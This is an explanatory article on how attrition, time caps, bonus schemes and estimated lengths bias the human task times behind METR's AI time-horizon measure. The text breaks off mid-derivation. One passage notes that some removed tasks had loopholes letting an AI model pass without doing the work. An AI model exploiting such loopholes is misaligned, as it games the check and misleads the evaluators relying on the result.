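# Human baseliner attrition and selection bias in timing long software tasks

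## How do human completion times set an AI model's time horizon?

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task that it is expected to complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR pays software engineers and other specialists, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt a collection of tasks against the clock. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and measures how their success rate falls as the human time grows. The human times are less reliable for long tasks. Nearly every baseliner succeeds on tasks of a few seconds, but on the longest tasks more than half of the attempts often fail, and the usual way of rating a task's length leaves those failures out.

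One of METR's tasks starts from a Python program that replays trades against past market data. The baseliner has to make it thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, while keeping all its functions. In an invented example, four baseliners attempt a task like this with an eight-hour limit. The first finishes after four and a half hours, and the automatic scorer accepts the result. The second gives up after two hours. The third submits a program after five hours, but it fails because it is only twelve times faster. The fourth is still working when the eight hours run out.

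The task length is four and a half hours. The four people worked a total of nineteen and a half hours, but fifteen of those hours don't affect the task length.

When several people succeed, Kwa and colleagues combine their times with the geometric mean. They multiply the n times together and take the nth root, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms and converting back. If another baseliner had finished just inside the cap, at eight hours, the task length would be √(4.5 × 8) = 6 hours, slightly under the ordinary average of 6.25. The gap between the two averages grows as the times spread out. For example, half an hour and eight hours have an ordinary average of 4.25 hours and a geometric mean of 2. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms form a bell curve, so a few people are very slow), and because it predicted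 AI success better than the ordinary mean did.

Kwa and colleagues dropped the failed attempts partly because they had too little data to use them properly. They would have needed enough attempts at each task to trace how the chance of success rises with time spent, and a typical task has about four, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many of the failures had no bearing on AI. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, some seem to have got bored or been interrupted, and the payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task for a more profitable one. They acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are.

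### What goes missing

The second baseliner in the example is a case of attrition, the loss of attempts because people stop before finishing. Attrition can cause selection bias, an error that occurs when the attempts that count differ systematically from those left out. If the second baseliner quit because she could see a full day's work ahead of her, then slow attempts are being left out and the average is calculated from the times of faster people.

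Dropping out for reasons unrelated to the task has a similar but less obvious effect. An attempt that needs eight hours is exposed to phone calls, fatigue and broken connections for longer than one that needs three, so even accidental interruptions remove more of the slow attempts. An eight-hour time cap also removes slow attempts, because no successful time can exceed eight hours, however long the people who ran out of time would have needed.

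An unfinished attempt still gives a minimum for how long the person needed: more than eight hours for the fourth baseliner and more than two for the second. Statisticians call these censored times and have standard methods for combining them with complete ones. The simplest methods assume that the moment a person stops gives no further information about how much longer they would have needed. That assumption fails when someone leaves because they don't expect to finish soon, a problem called informative censoring. The third baseliner's five hours are harder to treat as a censored time. He stopped because he thought he was done, or perhaps because he was guessing, so treating his time as censored means assuming that he would have reached a correct answer with more work.

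A fifth baseliner might read the task description and pick something easier. She leaves no completion time, not even a censored one, so methods that use partial attempts can't account for her. Her absence can still make the estimated task length too short, if the people willing to take on the hard task are quicker at it than she would have been. Declining to start is therefore a separate problem from dropping out, and a data set can record dropouts in detail without showing that anyone declined.

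### The people and the tasks

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience, with the software engineers having somewhat more. For the 2025 study they made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The outside contractors among them worked in the same computing environment as the AI models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. METR generally gives people and AI models the same instructions, and it asks the people to finish as quickly as possible, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

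Baseliners are as unfamiliar with a project as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and this makes them much slower. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overestimate the time an expert would need in their day job. Selection bias is a separate problem, which makes the lengths too short even as a measure of the time newcomers need.

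The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three sets, and attrition affects each of them differently.

HCAST supplies 97 tasks, in 46 families of similar tasks, from cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. They range from about a minute to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, a person looks up a fact on Wikipedia. In a task of just under an hour, they write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. The graphics-processor task described above is at the long end. Each task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. Where the score is a matter of degree, the baseliner and the AI model have the same target score. Kwa and colleagues expected that people with a few years' experience in the right field could solve most of these tasks. HCAST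 task lengths come from the successful attempts, or from a researcher's estimate where there are none, so these are the lengths that lost attempts distort.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. The baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and Kwa and colleagues set the task length at eight hours. The human results determine the pass mark, which is the average score of the people who worked for between seven and nine hours. If a baseliner left after three hours, the task length would stay the same, but the pass mark could change.

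The third set, SWAA (software atomic actions), has 66 single-step tasks of one to thirty seconds, included so that the scale can extend down to models as weak as GPT-2, from 2019. In one task, the person chooses which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR employees provided the times using a purpose-built web page, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. Attrition is minimal, since 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded. However, the researchers had already removed the few draft tasks that more than one person failed, which is itself a small form of selection.

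### Reading the horizon off a curve

AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 study, with software around them that lets them run commands and edit files. Each run is a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task length, which is the human time described above. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each model, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. Logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and fails most probable. Each task from a large family gets less weight so that near-copies do not dominate the fit.

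When a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, with task length measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2). A four-hour task is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. Its chance is about 23% on an eight-hour task and 65% on a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, at about 24 minutes, or a fifth of the length. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

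The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation bend. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range the relation was close to the assumed straight line. This supports the assumption for long tasks, though it doesn't test whether the human times for those tasks are right.

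An AI model's failed runs pull its curve down, but a person's failed attempt at an HCAST task usually has no effect on the task's time, t. The fit also treats t as exact, as *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out, even where t rests on one or two successes or on a guess. Any error in t therefore carries over to h. The formula uses only the difference between log h and log t, so if every task took people twice as long as its label, every model's horizon would also be twice as long.

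### Why the long tasks matter more now

If instead only the long tasks have the wrong labels, the error mainly affects strong models. A weak model fails an eight-hour task and would equally fail a sixteen-hour one, so changing the label hardly affects its horizon. A strong model's horizon is closer to the lengths of the long tasks and changes with their labels. The lost attempts on long tasks made no practical difference for GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, but they had begun to matter for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 110 minutes. If long tasks really take longer than their labels, recent models have longer horizons than the published figures, and the trend is steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore warned that they might be underestimating the pace of progress, which they put at one doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

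Models have since advanced to the long tasks for which human times are scarcest. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times; the rest had estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that it had few tasks left that the best models could not do. Since May, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection.

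The current measurements come from a newer collection of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR post of 20 November, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks with far longer estimated human times than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, and found some abilities still improving exponentially.

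Random error in the task lengths pushes up the published horizons of the strongest models, so biases in the other direction don't necessarily make those horizons too low. The error flattens the fitted curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. In a March 2026 research note on the older tasks, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

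Better measurements would settle much of this, but they are hard to get. In the 2025 study, METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. Timing a 30-hour task, the longest kind in HCAST, the same way would require a baseliner to work on one problem for nearly four full working days and solve it.

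## Why do people paid to do a long task give up or choose easier work?

A baseliner who abandons a long task may be making a sensible financial decision. METR pays by the hour and adds bonuses for success, so earnings depend on which tasks people attempt and finish. Someone who is three hours into a task and doubts she will solve it can often earn more by starting another one.

### The payment scheme

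METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a recruitment notice from around the start of 2025, offered $100 an hour, and possibly more to very skilled people, plus two bonuses. Anyone who solved a task would receive $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average to finish it. The fastest solver would receive a further $100 for each of those hours. On tasks scored by degree, this second bonus would go to the highest scorer, and if nobody solved the task, the baseliners would share this bonus equally.

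On top of hourly pay, METR paid $400 for success on a task that averaged eight hours, and another $800 for the fastest success. For a one-hour task, these bonuses were $50 and $100. METR had recently raised its rates, so people who made earlier attempts were probably paid less.

The scheme's success bonus pays less per hour on long tasks than on short ones if people are more likely to fail them. A person who works at the average pace and always succeeds earns a bonus of $50 an hour on either kind. But suppose she solves nine in ten short tasks and only four in ten long ones, and spends the average time on a task whether or not she solves it. Her bonus then averages $45 an hour on short tasks and $20 an hour on long ones.

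The speed bonus is twice the success bonus, and only one person can win it. A baseliner who suspects that someone else has already solved the task faster will expect to lose two-thirds of the possible bonus. Slow workers therefore have a stronger financial reason to leave than fast ones, and this alone can produce informative censoring.

Kwa and colleagues designed the scheme to collect successful attempts, but they acknowledge that it encouraged people to guess quickly and to give up early.

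### What it pays to do after three hours

In an invented example with bonuses of the size that METR's formula produces, a baseliner has spent three hours on a long task. She thinks another five hours would give her a 30% chance of solving it and earning a $400 bonus. Her expected bonus is 0.3 × $400 = $120, or $24 for each of the five hours. She could instead take a one-hour task with a $100 bonus that she thinks she has an 80% chance of earning. Her expected bonus would then be $80 an hour, so she does better per hour by switching. The three hours she has already worked make no difference, because METR pays her for them either way.

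Changing the terms changes the comparison:

| Terms | Staying, per hour | Switching, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As described, bonuses only | $24 | $80 |
| With hourly pay of $100 on both tasks | $124 | $180 |
| With a 60% chance of solving the long task | $48 | $80 |
| With a $1,000 bonus for the long task | $60 | $80 |
| With both the 60% chance and the $1,000 bonus | $120 | $80 |

Hourly pay doesn't affect her choice between the two tasks, because it adds the same amount to both. But if no other task is available, she earns $124 an hour by staying and nothing by leaving. Even with no hope of a solution, she would still earn $100 an hour until the paid time ran out. So hourly pay discourages people from going home, but it does little to stop them from switching tasks.

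With a $400 bonus, someone certain of success would earn $80 an hour on the long task, the same as on the short one. Someone with a 30% chance would need a bonus of about $1,333 to expect that rate. With a $1,000 bonus, the long task pays better on average only if the chance of success is above 40%, so if two equally able people put their chances at 50% and 30%, the first stays and the second leaves. Whether an attempt gets finished therefore depends partly on how optimistic the person is.

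Switching tasks also takes time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People who switch have to do this again for each new task, which makes the shortest tasks less attractive than they would be based on their bonuses alone.

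The same arithmetic explains the quick guesses. Suppose the baseliner can put together a guess in six minutes before leaving, with a 5% chance of being right. The expected bonus is $20, or $200 an hour, which is more than either of her other options pays. Kwa and colleagues mention that submitting too early is one of the few single mistakes that HCAST tasks penalize, but the penalty matters little to someone who is about to give up anyway. If her guess is wrong, her attempt looks like one by someone who honestly believed they had finished. If it is right, it counts as a success after three hours and six minutes and may pull the task length down.

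### What the reason for leaving reveals

METR left out failed attempts partly because baseliners "often failed for non-relevant reasons", as Thomas Kwa wrote in a January note (METR, 2026). A reason is relevant here if it gives information about how long the task takes.

The time cap is the simplest reason people stop, because it is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on how the work is going. But it can also make people quit before they reach it. Someone who realises after five hours that she needs at least six more cannot finish within the paid time, so she may leave at once. Her recorded time is then five hours, although she had good reason to expect the task to take at least eleven.

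She left because of poor prospects, which, of all the reasons for stopping, is the best evidence of task length. It is still imperfect, because she may have misjudged how much work remained, and her decision also depended on what else she could do. If several easy tasks had become available that afternoon, people with only an hour or two left might have quit too.

Failures caused by missing expertise are harder to interpret. METR wants to know how long a task takes someone with the right background, and a network specialist's failure to write code for a graphics processor is little evidence of how long a graphics programmer would need. But in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein said that a failure by someone with the right background is evidence that the task is harder, and that it would be good to include it.

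Researchers would also have to decide who had the right background. METR screens applicants with a paid assessment task, which it expects to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and it accepts people without formal credentials if they do well. Passing one test doesn't guarantee that a person can do every task in that field. But if researchers conclude afterwards that anyone who failed must have lacked expertise, no failure can count as evidence that a task is long. Expertise is also a matter of degree. In the 50 recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding.

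Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised the more basic objection that timing only the people who can do a task may hide how hard it is. Most people who can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand take a couple of minutes. People who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long, but far fewer people can do it. Rein replied that METR wants to exclude this kind of difficulty and hopes to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires than to the rarity of the knowledge. That is a good reason to exclude failures caused by missing knowledge, but it doesn't justify excluding people who had the knowledge and left because too many steps remained.

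Interruptions are the least informative reason for quitting when estimating how long a task takes, although long attempts are more likely to be interrupted. Boredom is moderately informative, since people may get bored because the task is long.

These reasons can all look the same to an observer. Kwa and colleagues write that some people gave up "for unclear reasons", and they offer interruption and boredom only as possibilities. A baseliner who quit because another task paid better might leave an identical recording. The researchers' view that a substantial fraction of the failures had nothing to do with AI is plausible, but it depends on guesses about motives, and their account of the payment scheme suggests that many people had a financial motive related to the length of the task.

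### Choosing before the clock starts

The same incentives apply before baseliners start a task, when they can read the instructions and choose a different one. Organisers may also never offer a hard task to someone they expect to fail, and if they need successful times, they have a strong incentive to give the hardest tasks to their strongest people.

An invented example shows how this can compress the scale of task lengths. Strong engineers need one hour for an easy task and six for a hard one, and average engineers need twice as long for each. If one engineer of each kind does both tasks, the geometric mean times are about 1.4 and 8.5 hours, so the hard task appears six times as long as the easy one. If the average engineer does only the easy task and the strong engineer only the hard one, the times are two and six hours, so the hard task appears only three times as long, even though nobody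 gave up and every recorded time is correct.

METR's bonuses could encourage this kind of sorting. The speed bonus on an eight-hour task is worth $800 to a person who expects to be the fastest and almost nothing to a person who doesn't, which makes long tasks relatively more attractive to strong engineers. But the best engineers might instead prefer to win a series of speed bonuses on short tasks. Slower people would then be left with the long tasks, and those tasks would look longer than they should. To find out which happened, a researcher would need to know who received each task, who turned it down, and how fast the same people were on other tasks.

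### A task writer's objections

In May 2025, a pseudonymous contributor raised several of these problems in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), writing that METR had let baseliners drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and had even given them a reason to. METR had also, in effect, cut them off at eight hours, so the measured times were likely to be at least slightly too short, especially for difficult tasks.

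A footnote to the post gives an example with two tasks. One takes people between 1 and 10 hours and the other between 1 and 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. With a strict cut-off at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours. Their geometric mean is about four hours, so both tasks would have about the same measured length. Yet 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second. This difference would show up in the number of failures but not in the successful times.

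The post is more critical of the estimated lengths. No baseliner had solved abstractapplic's own task, so the estimate came mainly from the hours reported by a playtester, someone who tries out a task before it is used. The task writer had to recruit and manage this playtester, and METR paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. Abstractapplic vouched for the honesty of both but worried that other contractors might exaggerate. In METR's data, the easy version of the task was estimated at 18 hours and the hard version at only 10.

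The two payment schemes therefore bias task lengths in opposite directions. Baseliners had reasons to leave slow attempts unfinished, which makes measured tasks look shorter, while task writers and playtesters had reasons to report long hours, which makes estimated tasks look longer. Estimated tasks tend to be harder, so abstractapplic argued that the two biases together would exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks and make AI progress look too fast. Kwa and colleagues had expected the opposite error, because they thought long tasks probably took longer than their labels indicated. The two views are compatible, because Kwa and colleagues were discussing the effect of counting only successful attempts, which doesn't apply to a task with no successes.

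To see whether the estimated task times mattered, abstractapplic repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with measured times. The forecast hardly changed, with AI models still managing month-long tasks before 2030. This may be because METR had corrected the estimates well, or because AI models failed nearly all of the estimated tasks, so that changing their lengths made little difference. abstractapplic warned that this might not last as models improved. Because so few of the longest tasks have measured times, the reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence about the strongest models since then.

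Two METR researchers replied, mainly about another part of the post, where abstractapplic had redone the forecast using only tasks that METR had kept entirely private. The forecast date for month-long tasks had at first come out much later, in 2039. Kwa answered that this left 32 of the 170 tasks, too few for a useful result. He explained that METR had built the smallest collection that would give acceptable error margins, and had already spent over $150,000 on baselining. He wished every task had a measured time, but he expected METR to move on to a different way of assessing safety before that happened. Megan Kinniment pointed out that the filter had removed the easiest tasks, without which the older models had no measurable horizon. When abstractapplic put the short tasks back, the date moved to 2030.

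Neither reply addressed the dropped tasks or the playtesters' pay. Kinniment did say that METR was most confident that the trend was exponential, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in the exact horizons of individual models. Lost attempts are a bigger problem for exact horizons than for the existence of a trend. But Kwa's remark about money means that in 2025 METR did not expect to be able to measure the missing times soon.

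### Developers who would not work without AI

METR had a more severe selection problem in a separate study of how much AI tools speed up programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced on 24 February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part in a study that required them to do some of their work without AI.

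METR's first study, from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The second study began in August 2025 and had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first study (METR, 2026). The developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one in advance. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long the work took. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study.

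In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

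The developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks and people were likely those AI helped most. It describes the data as only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

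Leaving out even a few tasks can greatly change the measured time saving. In another invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Seven would take ten hours each by hand and nine hours each with AI, and the other three would take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest savings, the measured saving is only 10%.

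As in baselining, people avoided work they expected to be long and unrewarding, and the work they avoided differed systematically from the rest. Both studies lost some tasks before the start and others after it, and pay probably played a part in both. METR believes the extra selection came mainly from developers' higher expectations of AI, and that the pay cut also contributed. But expectations and pay both changed between the two developer studies, so we can't tell from the comparison how many people a higher rate would have kept.

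The developer study differs from baselining in two important ways. The developers brought their own tasks, so METR never learned what most of the withheld ones were, whereas in baselining METR supplies the tasks and at least knows which ones lack a successful time. The developer study also compared work with and without AI. Much of the error would have cancelled out if people had abandoned similar tasks at the same rate in both conditions, but they were more reluctant to work without AI, which biased the comparison. Baselining estimates a task's length from one condition, so any loss of slow attempts makes the estimate shorter.

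METR has since tried a design that removes some of these choices. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot from 30 November, gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model extra training) run faster. Each person had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back an awkward task. However, the design doesn't supply the human completion times used to measure task lengths, because those have to come from people working unaided.

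METR's recruitment notice allowed baseliners to use the internet but not language models, and Kwa and colleagues threw out some attempts because people had used AI tools anyway. By early 2026, some developers were refusing to do even half of their tasks without AI. An eight-hour baseline attempt would require them to work that way for a full day. The engineers who still accept such work may be those who rely on AI least, and they could be faster or slower than other engineers.

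## How many attempts fail, and how are the missing times filled in?

Roughly half of the attempts at the longer tasks in METR's 2025 study failed. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 attempts (51%) succeeded on HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sets whose tasks take a minute or more. On the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts (95%) succeeded.

The SWAA rules left little room for attrition, and no task required hours of work that a person might abandon. On a multiple-choice task, the clock stopped as soon as the person picked an answer. On a fill-in-the-blank task, they could keep trying until they got it right or skipped it. A failure was therefore a wrong choice or a skipped question.

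The 51% is an average over tasks of very different lengths. Most people finish the short HCAST tasks, but the success rate on the longer ones is often below 50%. The SWAA tasks took up almost none of the 2,529 hours worked, so the other 558 attempts must have averaged about four and a half hours each. Because only about half of them succeeded, METR paid for nearly nine hours of work per recorded success.

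### Two counts of the same attempts

An appendix to the same paper gives a different total of about 460 HCAST attempts, again with 286 successes (62%). Both
HCAST alone and HCAST and RE-Bench combined can't have 286 successes unless no RE-Bench attempt counts as a success.

The two totals differ by roughly 98 attempts, probably because the success count leaves out RE-Bench. Leaving it out would make sense, because the RE-Bench pass mark was itself an average of baseliners' scores. If Kwa and colleagues had marked the same people against it, about half would have failed however good they were.

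On this reading, 62% is the better figure for HCAST, though it may still be too low. The 460 attempts seem to include some that Kwa and colleagues removed for other reasons, such as attempts at HCAST tasks outside the study's 97 and attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools. These attempts aren't evidence that someone failed one of the study's tasks.

Flawed tasks may have caused some of the remaining failures. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. METR says these tasks generally had a confusing description, a scoring error or a loophole that let an AI model pass without doing the work. An attempt would have counted as a failure if the baseliner misread a confusing description or the scorer rejected a correct answer. It is unclear how often this happened.

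Both totals combine people who gave up with people who ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer, so neither is an attrition rate. The share of attempts that people abandoned must be smaller than the share that failed, but the totals don't show by how much.

### Tasks that nobody finished on the clock

In the 2025 study, 21 tasks had estimated lengths, all of them among the 97 from HCAST.

METR explains in its March 2026 research note that a task can lack a successful time because everyone who tried it failed, because nobody chose to try it, or because METR never asked anyone to. The task gets an estimated time in each case, even though the reason affects what a researcher can infer about its length. A task is probably long if three qualified people each worked on it for eight hours without success, but it could be any length if nobody was free to try it that month.

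Tasks with estimated lengths can still be completed. Kwa and colleagues checked that at least one person could complete each task from its instructions. Many of those people were METR's own staff or worked under different conditions, so their attempts are not among the 558.

METR estimates the missing times from quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions, and from the measured lengths of similar tasks. Sometimes a researcher also consults an expert. A quality-assurance run records real work, but its time can overstate or understate the task's length. The tester may stop to report faults, which adds time, or may already know roughly how the solution goes, which saves time.

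Failed attempts can affect a task's estimated length, but never its measured length. abstractapplic, whose own task no baseliner solved, says those failures gave METR a lower bound for it. Suppose four baseliners fail a task and a researcher, taking their struggles into account, estimates it at 20 hours. If a fifth person then solves it in six hours, the task length drops to six hours and the four failures are ignored.

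### The longest tasks

METR's collection has grown mainly by adding tasks from HCAST, including many long ones with no measured time.

| | 2025 study | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| – with measured times | 6 | 5 |
| – with estimated lengths | 8 | 26 |

Between the 2025 study and Time Horizon 1.1, the number of long tasks more than doubled, while the number with measured times fell by one. The share of long tasks with measured times therefore fell from 43% to 16%. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks in the update, so a task's recorded length could change even if the task stayed in the collection.

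The lengths of the five long tasks that METR lists as measured may not be measured completion times either. Time Horizon 1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks, whose eight-hour length is the time limit. The earlier collection had six measured long tasks, and Kwa and colleagues give the number of RE-Bench tasks as seven in one place and six in another. The matching numbers are probably not a coincidence, because under the time cap, successful times on an HCAST task could average eight hours or more only if people finished at the last moment or ran over. If the five are the RE-Bench tasks, METR did not get any of the 31 longest task lengths by timing people until they finished.

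Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

Newsroom America reports that the results for some of the open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues depend on the quality of the work. In one task, AI models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging quality doesn't require a person to finish the task while being timed, but it also doesn't provide the human time needed to calculate a time horizon.

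### How far off is a typical length?

METR's March 2026 note measures the random error in task lengths based on successful attempts and in those based on estimates. It finds that 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of about four.

To estimate how much times vary between attempts, METR used tasks that at least two people had completed. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and that the logarithm of this factor follows a bell curve with the same spread for every task. The true length is unknown, so METR used the geometric mean of the successful times instead. The standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm was 0.78. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so under this model about 80% of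 times fall within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or about 2.7, of the true length. METR rounds this to three.

To measure the error in the estimates, METR used tasks whose lengths were estimated before anyone had completed them successfully. It treated the successful times as the true lengths and measured how far the estimates missed. The standard deviation of the errors was 1.05, which gives a factor of 3.8.

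Averaging helps with measured lengths. The geometric mean of n independent attempts has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n, so four attempts halve it. For a task with a true length of four hours, METR's figures imply these ranges:

| Source of the length | 80% fall within a factor of | Range for a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 3.8 | 1 to 15 hours |
| One successful attempt | 2.7 | 1.5 to 11 hours |
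| Two successful attempts | 2.0 | 2 to 8 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 1.6 | 2.4 to 6.6 hours |

Errors this large can put tasks in the wrong order. If one task takes twice as long as another, independent estimates of their lengths will show it as the shorter one about a third of the time. This makes it less surprising that METR's data list the easy version of abstractapplic's task as longer than the hard one.

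If METR's figures are right, an estimate is not much worse than a single success as a measure of how long a task takes, so dropping the estimate as soon as one person finishes throws away useful information. In the example of the 20-hour estimate and the six-hour success, giving each its proper statistical weight would put the task at about nine hours.

### Both checks depend on people who finished

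The factor of three describes how much successful people's times differ. If slow people tend to drop out, the remaining times can agree closely and still all be too short. Comparing those times with each other would not reveal the error, because METR uses the same times to estimate the true length.

The time cap probably makes the scatter look too small on long tasks. According to the table, an attempt at a four-hour task could easily take 11 hours, but the cap would keep most such times out of the data. METR reports that its model fits the data reasonably well and that the scatter doesn't clearly change with task length. This finding gives some reason to apply the factor of three to longer tasks, although it covers only the range in which people finish.

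The check on the estimates has a more serious gap, because METR mainly needs estimates for tasks that no baseliner has completed successfully, and it can't check those. Leaving these tasks out can also bias the check. Suppose a researcher estimates two tasks at five hours each, but one really takes two hours and the other takes 40. Baseliners will finish the two-hour task, so it will enter the comparison as an overestimate. Nobody will finish the 40-hour task within the cap, so the far larger underestimate will be left out. The check could therefore find that estimates run too high on average even if they don't.

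METR thinks the lengths assigned to most of the longest tasks are too high, because the most extreme values in a set of noisy measurements are usually exaggerated. Suppose, for example, that 100 tasks really take four hours and ten really take 16, and that researchers estimate them all with the scatter METR found. About nine of the four-hour tasks and five of the 16-hour tasks would then be estimated at 16 hours or more, so most of the tasks that appear longest would really take four hours.

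The example assumes that there are far more four-hour tasks than 16-hour ones, and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. METR's collection does have fewer very long tasks than medium ones. METR also made the second assumption when it simulated the errors, but this is harder to defend because the evidence comes from tasks that people finished. If researchers tend to underestimate tasks that everyone fails, the two errors would partly cancel out, and nobody can say which is larger without completed times for some of these tasks.

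METR still has one reason to doubt some of its longest labels. It acknowledges in its note that a task estimated at six hours might really take two, and such an error would go unnoticed as long as nobody completed the task. Noise in the lengths is the part of the analysis the note's author feels least sure about.

### The price of measuring instead

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates what it would take to time people on a new set of very long tasks. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, at an expected cost of more than $1 million.

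The total is 3,200 hours if every attempt succeeds. On the terms METR advertised in early 2025, those 100 successes would cost $640,000: $320,000 in hourly pay, $160,000 in success bonuses and $160,000 in bonuses for the faster person on each task. If only half of all attempts succeeded, as in the 2025 study, METR would need another 100 attempts to get two successes per task. If the failures lasted as long as the successes, they would add $320,000 in hourly pay and bring the total to $960,000. Two successful times per task would be enough to estimate the task's length within a factor of two about 80% of the time, provided that the people who finished were typical of those who started.

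## How much shorter does a task look when only successful attempts count?

How much recorded times underestimate a task's length depends mainly on how many people fail to finish and whether they are the slower ones. The effect of a time cap is the easiest to calculate, because the cap removes exactly the people who would have needed longer.

### The effect of an eight-hour cap

Suppose that everyone works until they either solve the task or reach the cap, C. Let T be the time a person would need without a cap. Because completion times are roughly log-normal, ln T follows a bell curve centred on ln M, where M is the median time. The curve's standard deviation, σ, measures how widely people's times differ. For log-normal times, the median is also the geometric mean, so M is the task length that METR would expect to record if everybody finished.

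The calculation starts by expressing the cap as a number of standard deviations above or below the centre:

z = (ln C − ln M) / σ

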